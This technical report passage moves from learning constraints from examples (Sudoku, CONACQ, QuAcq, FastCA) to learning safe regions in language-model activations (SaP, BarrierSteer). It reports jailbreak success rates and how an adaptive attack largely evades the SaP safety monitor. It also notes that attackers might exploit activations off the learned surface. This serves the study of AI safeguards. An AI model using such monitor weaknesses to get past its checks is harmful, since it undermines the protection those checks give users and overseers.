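The accepted grid breaks only a ≠ d, so that rule is false and 32 rule sets remain. The rejected grid breaks b ≠ c, b ≠ d and c ≠ d. At least one of these is real, which leaves 28 rule sets. The learner can now classify some grids it has never seen:

| Grid (top row / bottom row) | Surviving candidates it breaks | Answer |
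|---|---|---|
| 2 3 / 1 2 | none | provably acceptable |
| 1 3 / 3 3 | b ≠ c, b ≠ d, c ≠ d | provably unacceptable |
| 1 2 / 2 3 | b ≠ c | undecided |
| 1 1 / 2 3 | a ≠ b | undecided |

An assignment is provably acceptable if it breaks no surviving candidate. A rejected example must break at least one real constraint, so any assignment that breaks all the surviving candidates broken by that example is provably unacceptable. In this case, two examples are enough to classify 15 of the 81 possible grids (6 of the 18 acceptable ones and 9 of the 63 unacceptable ones).

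*Constraint Acquisition* (Bessière, Koriche and colleagues, 2017) proves that such queries take time proportional to the number of examples times the number of candidates, or about 19 million steps for Sudoku with 1,000 examples. A candidate is provably real when some rejected example breaks no other surviving candidate, which is also the condition for a grid cell to be provably unsafe.

### What solved Sudokus reveal

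In Sudoku, one accepted example (a solved grid) removes half of the list, or 9,720 candidates (the figures in the next two paragraphs are calculated here). This is because the first number in each pair is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second, and each case breaks three of the six relations.

If two cells don't share a row, column or block, the false rule that they must differ remains a candidate until a solved grid has the same number in both. A random solved grid does so with probability 1/6 or 1/9, depending on the cells' positions. After 100 random solved grids, there is about a 1% chance that any false candidate remains. Once they are all eliminated, the learner can prove that every valid Sudoku is acceptable, but it can't prove that any grid is unacceptable, because without a rejected example there may be no rules at all.

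Random fillings reveal much less. Bessière and colleagues gave CONACQ 100 randomly filled 9 by 9 grids and a list of 6,480 candidate constraints. None of the grids was a valid Sudoku, so CONACQ couldn't remove any candidates, but adding one solved grid halved the list.

### Which questions stay hard

Different rule sets can accept the same assignments. For example, a ≤ b and b ≤ c together imply a ≤ c, so adding a ≤ c as a third rule doesn't change which assignments are accepted. The learner has fully identified the rules once all the remaining rule sets accept the same assignments.

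Bessière and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known. Classifying one given assignment is easy, but the learner has to show that the whole space contains no undecided assignment. Their proof, which holds up, translates a graph into examples so that an undecided assignment exists exactly when three colors are enough to color the graph's dots so that no line joins two dots of the same color.

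An active learner chooses assignments and asks the person about them. The ideal assignment to ask about breaks exactly one surviving candidate that no other evidence bears on, because either answer then halves the number of rule sets. Deciding whether some assignment breaks a given number of surviving candidates is NP-complete.

For true Sudoku rules, no complete grid can be such a question (derived here). Suppose a grid breaks only one rule, by having two 5s in one row. Each of the nine columns contains one 5, so the grid has nine. But counting by rows gives ten, with two in that row and one in each of the other eight. Similar counts show that the only broken rule can't be in a column or block either. This may help explain why CONACQ couldn't identify even the 56 rules of a 4 by 4 Sudoku within 1,000 questions. Bessière and colleagues suggest that the implications they supplied between candidates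 weren't useful for Sudoku's groups of "≠" rules.

CONACQ did better on Golomb rulers, in which every pair of marks must be a different distance apart. For four marks, it found the right rules after 75 questions and needed 20 more to prove that it had finished. For eight marks, it needed 993 questions, and the person would have accepted only one of the proposed rulers.

Bessière and colleagues also state that identifying some rule sets takes exponentially many questions about complete assignments. The theorem is true, but their proof appears to contain a mistake (the correction is derived here). The proof uses n separate pairs of variables with values 0, 1 and 2. The rule for each pair is either that the values match or that they are opposite (one 0 and one 1). Two 2s satisfy both rules. This gives 2^n possible rule sets, and they claim that a "no" answer eliminates at most one of them. But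 setting one pair to 0 and 0 and every other variable to 2 reveals that pair's rule, so n questions are enough to identify the whole rule set.

The proof works if the variables form a chain, with one of the two rules on each link. Any assignment that mixes 2s with other values breaks a link under every rule set, so the answer is always "no" and the learner gains no information. An assignment of only 0s and 1s satisfies exactly one of the 2^(m−1) rule sets for m variables, so in the worst case the learner has to try almost all of the rule sets one at a time.

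### Asking about part of an assignment

Questions about incomplete assignments avoid this exponential worst case. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2020) presents QuAcq, which can query a person about a Sudoku with only two cells filled. If the person rejects a 5 in both cells, the broken rule must involve those two cells. QuAcq can also start from a rejected complete assignment and narrow down which cells are responsible. According to Bessière and colleagues, the number of questions this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. But the person must be able to judge incomplete assignments.

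For Sudoku, three questions per pair of cells are always enough, because it only matters whether the first value is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. That makes at most 9,720 questions. If 100 solved grids have already removed every false candidate, 810 questions remain, one for each true rule (both totals are derived here).

Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, compared four active systems. Each of the last four columns gives the number of questions and the total time in seconds:

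| Problem | Variables | Candidates | QuAcq | MQuAcq | GrowAcq | FastCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81 | 19,440 | 9,000 / 3,298 | 7,000 / 1,023 | 5,000 / 166 | 18,000 / 395 |
| Nurse rostering | 105 | 32,760 | 11,000 / 3,231 | 9,000 / 1,421 | 5,000 / 380 | 31,000 / 980 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 120 | 57,120 | 784 / 230 | 615 / 158 | 510 / 231 | 14,000 / 208 |

*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) introduced MQuAcq, which learns several rules from each rejected assignment. GrowAcq uses estimated probabilities to choose its questions. The new system, FastCA, tests the candidate rules one by one, asking about only the variables in each rule. It asks more questions but chooses each one quickly, which suits a program that answers automatically. If a person took five seconds per answer, GrowAcq's 5,000 Sudoku questions would take about seven hours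 (calculated here).

At least one of the published counts must be wrong. Belmecheri and colleagues prove that FastCA needs at most one question per candidate, but they report 29,000 questions for a random problem with 12,250 candidates.

### Wrong answers

Like other version-space methods, CONACQ relies on correct answers. If the person accepts a bad assignment, the learner deletes every true rule that the assignment breaks. If the person rejects a good one, the learner may adopt a false rule or be left with no rule set that fits the answers.

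FastCA limits the damage from wrong answers because it tests every candidate, so an error about one pair of cells doesn't affect its questions about other pairs. Belmecheri and colleagues replaced the person answering the questions with a neural network that was sometimes wrong. On Sudoku, FastCA reached 100% accuracy, while the other three systems, whose later questions depend on earlier answers, reached 33% to 46%. But the network's training examples came from the true rules, and each example covered only the cells that one rule connects. Producing them required much of the knowledge the learner was supposed to discover.

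FastCA's accuracy was 94% with a network trained on both complete and incomplete grids. High accuracy can be misleading here because only 4.2% of the 19,440 candidates are true. If the network accepted everything, FastCA would reject every candidate and still be right about 95.8% of them (calculated here).

*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) addresses false rules that happen to fit a few examples. If the only two examples of a 4 by 4 Sudoku both have four different numbers on the main diagonal, a learner may adopt that as a rule. The paper's system gives each candidate rule a confidence score, asks a person questions designed to refute it, and updates the score after each answer. If the answers refute a rule, the system checks whether it holds for fewer cells.

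A learner that keeps every consistent rule set avoids this mistake because it treats the diagonal rule as possible but unproven. If a grid repeated a number on the diagonal but obeyed the other surviving rules, the learner would leave it undecided.

Confidence scores tolerate some errors but don't provide a guarantee. According to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), research on noisy examples is recent and still lacks a clearly defined, realistic use case.

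### A rule missing from the list

If a real rule is missing from the list, both kinds of guaranteed label can be wrong. Suppose the 2 by 2 grid has an extra rule that cell a can't be 3, but the list still contains only the six "≠" rules (this example is original to this report). The learner would wrongly guarantee that the grid 3 1 / 2 3 is acceptable, because the only listed rule it breaks is a ≠ d, which the accepted example removed.

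If the person then rejects 3 2 / 2 1 because of the 3 in cell a, the learner attributes the rejection to b ≠ c, the only candidate that this grid violates. It then wrongly classifies 1 2 / 2 3 as unacceptable. If the person accepts that grid, no rule set fits, which reveals the mistake.

A longer list makes this mistake less likely. In Sudoku, the learner could replace the six relations for each pair of cells with 81 candidates that each forbid one combination of values. This list has 3,240 × 81 = 262,440 candidates and can express any rule about two cells. But the learner then needs about 1,400 random solved grids, instead of 100, to remove all the false candidates with the same 99% probability (calculated here).

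Balafas and colleagues describe two systems, ACQNOGOODS and LLMACQ, that work with forbidden combinations and need no list in advance. LLMACQ uses a language model to extract the broken rule from a person's explanation of why an assignment is wrong, which reduces the number of questions.

### Why the list stays short

The list stays manageable because each rule involves only a few variables. With n variables, t relations and at most k variables per rule, there are at most n^k · t candidates. For a fixed k, this grows polynomially, while the number of assignments grows exponentially. The following sizes are calculated here for Sudokus with six relations:

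| Grid | Assignments | Candidates | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 4 × 10^9 | 720 | 56 |
| 9 by 9 | 2 × 10^77 | 19,440 | 810 |
| 16 by 16 | 2 × 10^308 | 195,840 | 4,992 |

The advantage disappears if a rule can involve any number of variables. An "all different" rule could apply to any subset of the 81 cells, which gives about 2 × 10^24 candidates. Balafas and colleagues keep this list short by looking for patterns in rows, columns, blocks and diagonals. This makes the search practical, but their system can miss a rule that applies to an irregular group of cells.

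The same idea could shrink the grids used for robots (derived here). If each rule restricted only two of a pose's six coordinates, the learner could replace the full grid's 64 million cells with a 20 by 20 grid for each of the 15 pairs, or 6,000 cells in total. However, an unsafe pose could break a rule in any of the 15 grids, so it would be harder to tell which rule was responsible. Pairwise rules also can't describe a ball-shaped obstacle, because whether a point is inside the ball depends on three coordinates together.

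## A safe region inside a language model's activations

Nobody has a short list of candidate rules for what a language model may write. As a model reads or writes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, look for a safe region in the space of activations. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns one polytope (a region bounded by flat faces) and doesn't keep the others that fit the data.

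### How SaP learns its faces and uses them

SaP needs no cost function, because its training data include unsafe examples as well as safe ones. The data are a model's responses, each labeled safe or unsafe, and the layer 20 activations for every token in them. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which later retested SaP, explains that each token has the same label as its whole response. In that retest, 320 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack (ways of wording a request so that the model complies) gave about 2.75 million labeled activations per model.

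An encoder first turns each activation h into 16,384 features. It multiplies h by a matrix W, adds a vector b and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The features must then satisfy one linear inequality per face:

```
z = ReLU(W h + b)
safe  when  φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k  for every face k
```

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the face directions φ and the thresholds ξ together. The loss penalizes any safe activation that isn't inside every face by some margin, and any unsafe activation that isn't beyond at least one face by the same margin. Extra terms keep most features at zero and spread the task of excluding unsafe activations across the faces.

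As the model generates text, SaP checks the activation at each new token. If the activation is outside the polytope, SaP can flag the response or steer it by replacing the activation with a nearby one that satisfies the inequalities. SaP finds the replacement by gradient descent, using 100 steps per token by default.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B and found that attacks succeeded less often, while the models kept their performance on standard tasks. They also varied the number of faces from 1 to 60. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defense stopped improving at about 20 to 30 faces and that classification accuracy leveled off at about 30 to 40. Individual faces specialized in different kinds of harm, although the training labels didn't distinguish those kinds.

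### Two later tests

Tran and colleagues split 400 harmful behaviors into 320 for training and 80 for testing. They say that some earlier tests included behaviors that also appeared in training, which may explain why SaP did worse in theirs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The adaptive attack, which played no part in training, adjusts itself to the defended model:

| Model | Nine attacks, no defense | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defense | SaP | BarrierSteer |
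|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

SaP helped against familiar kinds of attack on three of the four models, but barely helped against the adaptive attack. Either the polytope accepted activations that led to harmful text, or steering failed to change the answer. The 8.0 for Gemma seems to be a mistake, since the rates Tran and colleagues list for the nine separate attacks average 10.0.

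This comparison comes from the paper that introduced BarrierSteer, so it isn't neutral. But BarrierSteer had slightly fewer parameters than SaP, and trying five steering strengths for SaP on Gemma made almost no difference. BarrierSteer replaces SaP's flat faces with small neural networks and computes each correction from a formula, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token instead of 191. It also learns a single region, and its guarantee holds only if that region captures what is actually unsafe.

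Uehara and colleagues asked how many faces are needed. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features, and learned a separate polytope for each of 14 kinds of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, they report that two faces were best for 12 of the 14 kinds, with accuracies from 95% to 99%, and they report no result for one of the other two. The procedure can't choose fewer than two faces, because it groups the unsafe examples into clusters and picks the number of clusters by a score that compares clusters with one another. The result therefore suggests that a few directions are enough, but it doesn't show that two are better than one.

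In a separate test with 482 prompts on Qwen2-1.5B, their polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### What the consistent set would contain

Different polytopes can fit the same data about equally well. When Tran and colleagues repeated SaP's training on Qwen2-1.5B, the success rate of the nine attacks averaged 5.4% across runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. A learner that kept every polytope that fits the data would have to search a very large space of parameters.

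SaP has 25,673,758 parameters for Qwen2-1.5B, whose activations each have 1,536 numbers. The encoder accounts for 25,182,208 of these parameters and the 30 faces for the rest. The largest consistent set that Chou and colleagues extracted had 30 parameters and was for the robot in a maze.

The encoder causes a worse problem than the size of the set (this argument is derived here). Suppose the learner allows one more face than the data require, and three more features. Take any activation k that isn't among the examples, and choose a direction u along which no example has the same coordinate as k. With t = u · (h − k), three features can form a narrow spike:

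```
ReLU(t + ε) − 2 ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − ε)    equals ε at k, and 0 wherever |t| ≥ ε
```

If ε is small enough, the spike is zero at every example. A face that limits the spike to ε/2 then excludes k without changing how any example is classified. So only the safe examples are guaranteed safe, as with a spare box. To guarantee anything more, the learner has to hold the encoder fixed and treat only the faces as unknown.

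The labels also need to change. If a model answers the same request twice, once harmlessly and once harmfully, and both answers begin with "Sure", the activation at that first word is the same both times. That point is then labeled both safe and unsafe, so no region fits the labels (derived here). A learner that relies on consistency should instead treat an unsafe response like an unsafe trajectory and assume only that at least one of its activations is unsafe.

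### Two faces are already hard

If the encoder is fixed and each point in feature space is labeled separately, a linear program can decide whether any polytope with one face fits the labels. With two faces, the problem is NP-complete, as Megiddo showed in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* (1988).

A short proof, set out here, uses the set-splitting problem from the section on unions of boxes, which colors elements red or blue so that no listed subset is all one color. Give each element an axis, and encode the problem as follows:

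- The unit vector of each element is unsafe.
- The origin is safe, and so is the sum of the unit vectors in each subset.

With elements 1, 2 and 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the safe points are (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). Coloring 1 and 3 red and 2 blue gives two faces that fit:

```
red     x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≤ ½     excludes (1,0,0) and (0,0,1)
blue   −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ ½     excludes (0,1,0)
```

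The same construction works for larger subsets, with larger negative coefficients. Conversely, any two faces that fit give a coloring, in which each element takes the color of a face that excludes its unit vector. No subset has only one color, because a single face, a · x ≤ c, can't exclude all of its elements. The origin is safe, so c is at least 0. If the face excluded every element, each would have a coefficient above c. The coefficients would then add up to more than c, so the face would also exclude the subset's sum, which is safe.

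With more colors, the same encoding works for any larger fixed number of faces. Megiddo also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if both the number of faces and the dimension are fixed, but this helps little when there are thousands of dimensions.

SaP uses gradient descent to find a polytope that classifies most examples correctly. But guaranteeing a label requires proving that no polytope fits, which gradient descent can't do.

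Even in the easy case of one face, labeled examples may not determine whether a new point is safe (derived here). In n dimensions, a linear function can take any chosen values at n + 1 points, provided they don't all lie on a common flat surface, so one face can match any labels for those points. With 4,096 labeled examples in 4,096 dimensions, any new point off the flat surface through them could be either safe or unsafe.

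### With unlimited faces, the safe region is a hull

If the learner allows any number of faces, the class contains every polytope, and an intersection of polytopes is again convex. By the closure principle from the robot-arm section, the guaranteed-safe region is then the convex hull of the safe examples. A linear program checks whether a point k is in it:

```
find       weights w_i ≥ 0, one for each safe example z_i
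such that  Σ w_i = 1   and   Σ w_i z_i = k
```

The program is large but manageable. The retest data for Qwen2-1.5B contain 2,340,020 safe activations. If the program uses the 1,536 numbers in each activation directly, it has 1,537 equations, and the examples take up about 14 gigabytes (calculated for this report).

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, had already used the hull in this way for reinforcement learning. They compute the average total of each feature that each of several safe policies produces. The unknown constraints limit weighted sums of these totals. If the learner picks one of the policies at random for each run, their averages mix in the same proportions, so the mixture is also safe. They prove that every policy whose averages lie in the hull is safe, and that no larger set can be guaranteed safe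 without further assumptions.

Convexity of the safe region is only an assumption for activations. A language model may never produce the midpoint between two safe activations, and text generated from that midpoint would not necessarily be safe.

### The same samples in a box and in a hull

Querying the hull takes little compute, but in high dimensions the hull can contain almost none of the region the samples come from. For comparison, the formula from the robot-arm section shows that the smallest box around N uniform samples from an n-dimensional box covers on average ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^n of that box, because the samples span (N − 1)/(N + 1) of each axis on average and the axes are independent.

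The table compares the box with the hull (calculated here). The number of samples needed for a hull grows roughly as 2.14^n, a rate that holds only when n is large, so the first row has no entry for it:

| Dimensions | Share covered by the box around 100 samples | Samples for half the volume, box | Samples for half the volume, hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 18 | not estimated |
| 60 | 30% | about 170 | about 10^20 |
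| 1,536 | 5 × 10^−14 | about 4,400 | about 10^507 |
| 4,096 | 3 × 10^−36 | about 11,800 | about 10^1,353 |

A hundred samples are far too few to learn a box in 4,096 dimensions, but 11,800 are enough and are easy to collect. Nobody could collect enough to learn the hull, because the hull of the examples fills the box only if they include all 2^4,096 corners, whereas two opposite corners are enough to determine the box itself.

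*On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) shows that when fewer than roughly 2^(n/2) points are sampled from an n-dimensional ball, almost certainly none lies inside the convex hull of the others. For 4,096 dimensions, that number is about 10^616. With fewer samples than that, the next safe sample will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the earlier ones and so be undecided.

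However carefully the examples are chosen, the hull of N examples in an n-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^n of the ball's volume. For each example x_i, consider the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the center to x_i. If a point z lies outside all of these smaller balls, then z · x_i < z · z for every example, taking the center as the origin. The same inequality holds for every weighted average of the examples, so z can't be one of those averages, which make up the hull. The smaller balls therefore cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 1/2^n of its volume.

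Llama-2-7B had 2,652,477 safe activations in the retest. If that many points fell uniformly in a 4,096-dimensional box, the smallest box around them would cover 99.7% of the original box on average. The convex hull of that many points in a ball of the same dimension would cover less than one part in 10^1,226 of the ball (both coverage figures were calculated for this report).

### Real activations are not uniform

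Activations cluster rather than filling a box or a ball evenly, and many may lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. Volume is then a poor measure of the guaranteed-safe region. A better measure is the probability that the next safe activation falls inside it.

A simple bound, derived here, limits the probability that a new safe activation falls outside the box, whatever the distribution. The activation falls outside only if it is higher or lower than all N examples on some axis, which has a probability of at most 2/(N + 1) for each axis. With 4,096 axes and the activations from Llama-2-7B, the probability of falling outside is at most 0.3% if the examples are independent. But a box that holds nearly all safe activations may well contain unsafe ones too. If it contains an entire unsafe response, no box fits the data.

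For the hull, the chance that the next sample is undecided equals the expected number of corners among N + 1 samples, divided by N + 1. This is because each of the N + 1 independent samples is equally likely to come last, and the last is outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the whole set. A researcher could estimate this chance by running the linear program on held-out safe activations.

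*Random Polytopes and the Wet Part for Arbitrary Probability Distributions* (Bárány, Fradelizi and colleagues, 2020) relates both the hull's coverage and its number of corners to the "wet part" of a distribution. A point is in the wet part if a flat cut can place it on a side that holds only a small share of the distribution. If no example falls on that side, the point is outside the hull.

To see how much the dimension matters, suppose the activations form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in each of m directions. A typical point is about √m standard deviations from the center. Cut through it at right angles to the line from the center, and count how many of 2.65 million independent samples would lie beyond the cut (calculated here):

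| Dimensions of the cloud | Share of the cloud beyond the cut | Expected samples beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7% | 19,000 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^−6 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 × 10^−8 | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | about 10^−892 | practically none |

At 30 dimensions, there is already a 94% chance that no sample lies beyond this cut, in which case the point is undecided. Tokens from the same response aren't independent, so the real data are equivalent to a smaller number of independent samples. The hull would therefore cover typical activations only if they varied in no more than perhaps ten or twenty directions.

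Even then, the coverage holds only for activations exactly on the low-dimensional surface. A point slightly off that surface, in a direction in which the examples never vary, is outside the hull and undecided. The learner could assume that such deviations are harmless, but an attacker might look for them.

The result of Uehara and colleagues suggests simplifying the problem differently, by keeping only the directions that matter for a kind of harm. If there were only two and they were known, the learner could compute the hull in a plane, where millions of examples would leave almost nothing undecided. But the directions come from the same data, so the labels would be guaranteed only if the directions were right. Two directions also may not completely separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones. When Uehara and colleagues trained one polytope with 36 faces on all 14 kinds of harm together,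 it misclassified 6% of the test examples. If unsafe examples lie inside the hull of the safe ones, no polytope can contain every safe example and exclude every unsafe one. Adding directions until the two groups separate makes the data consistent again, but each added direction leaves more of the space undecided.
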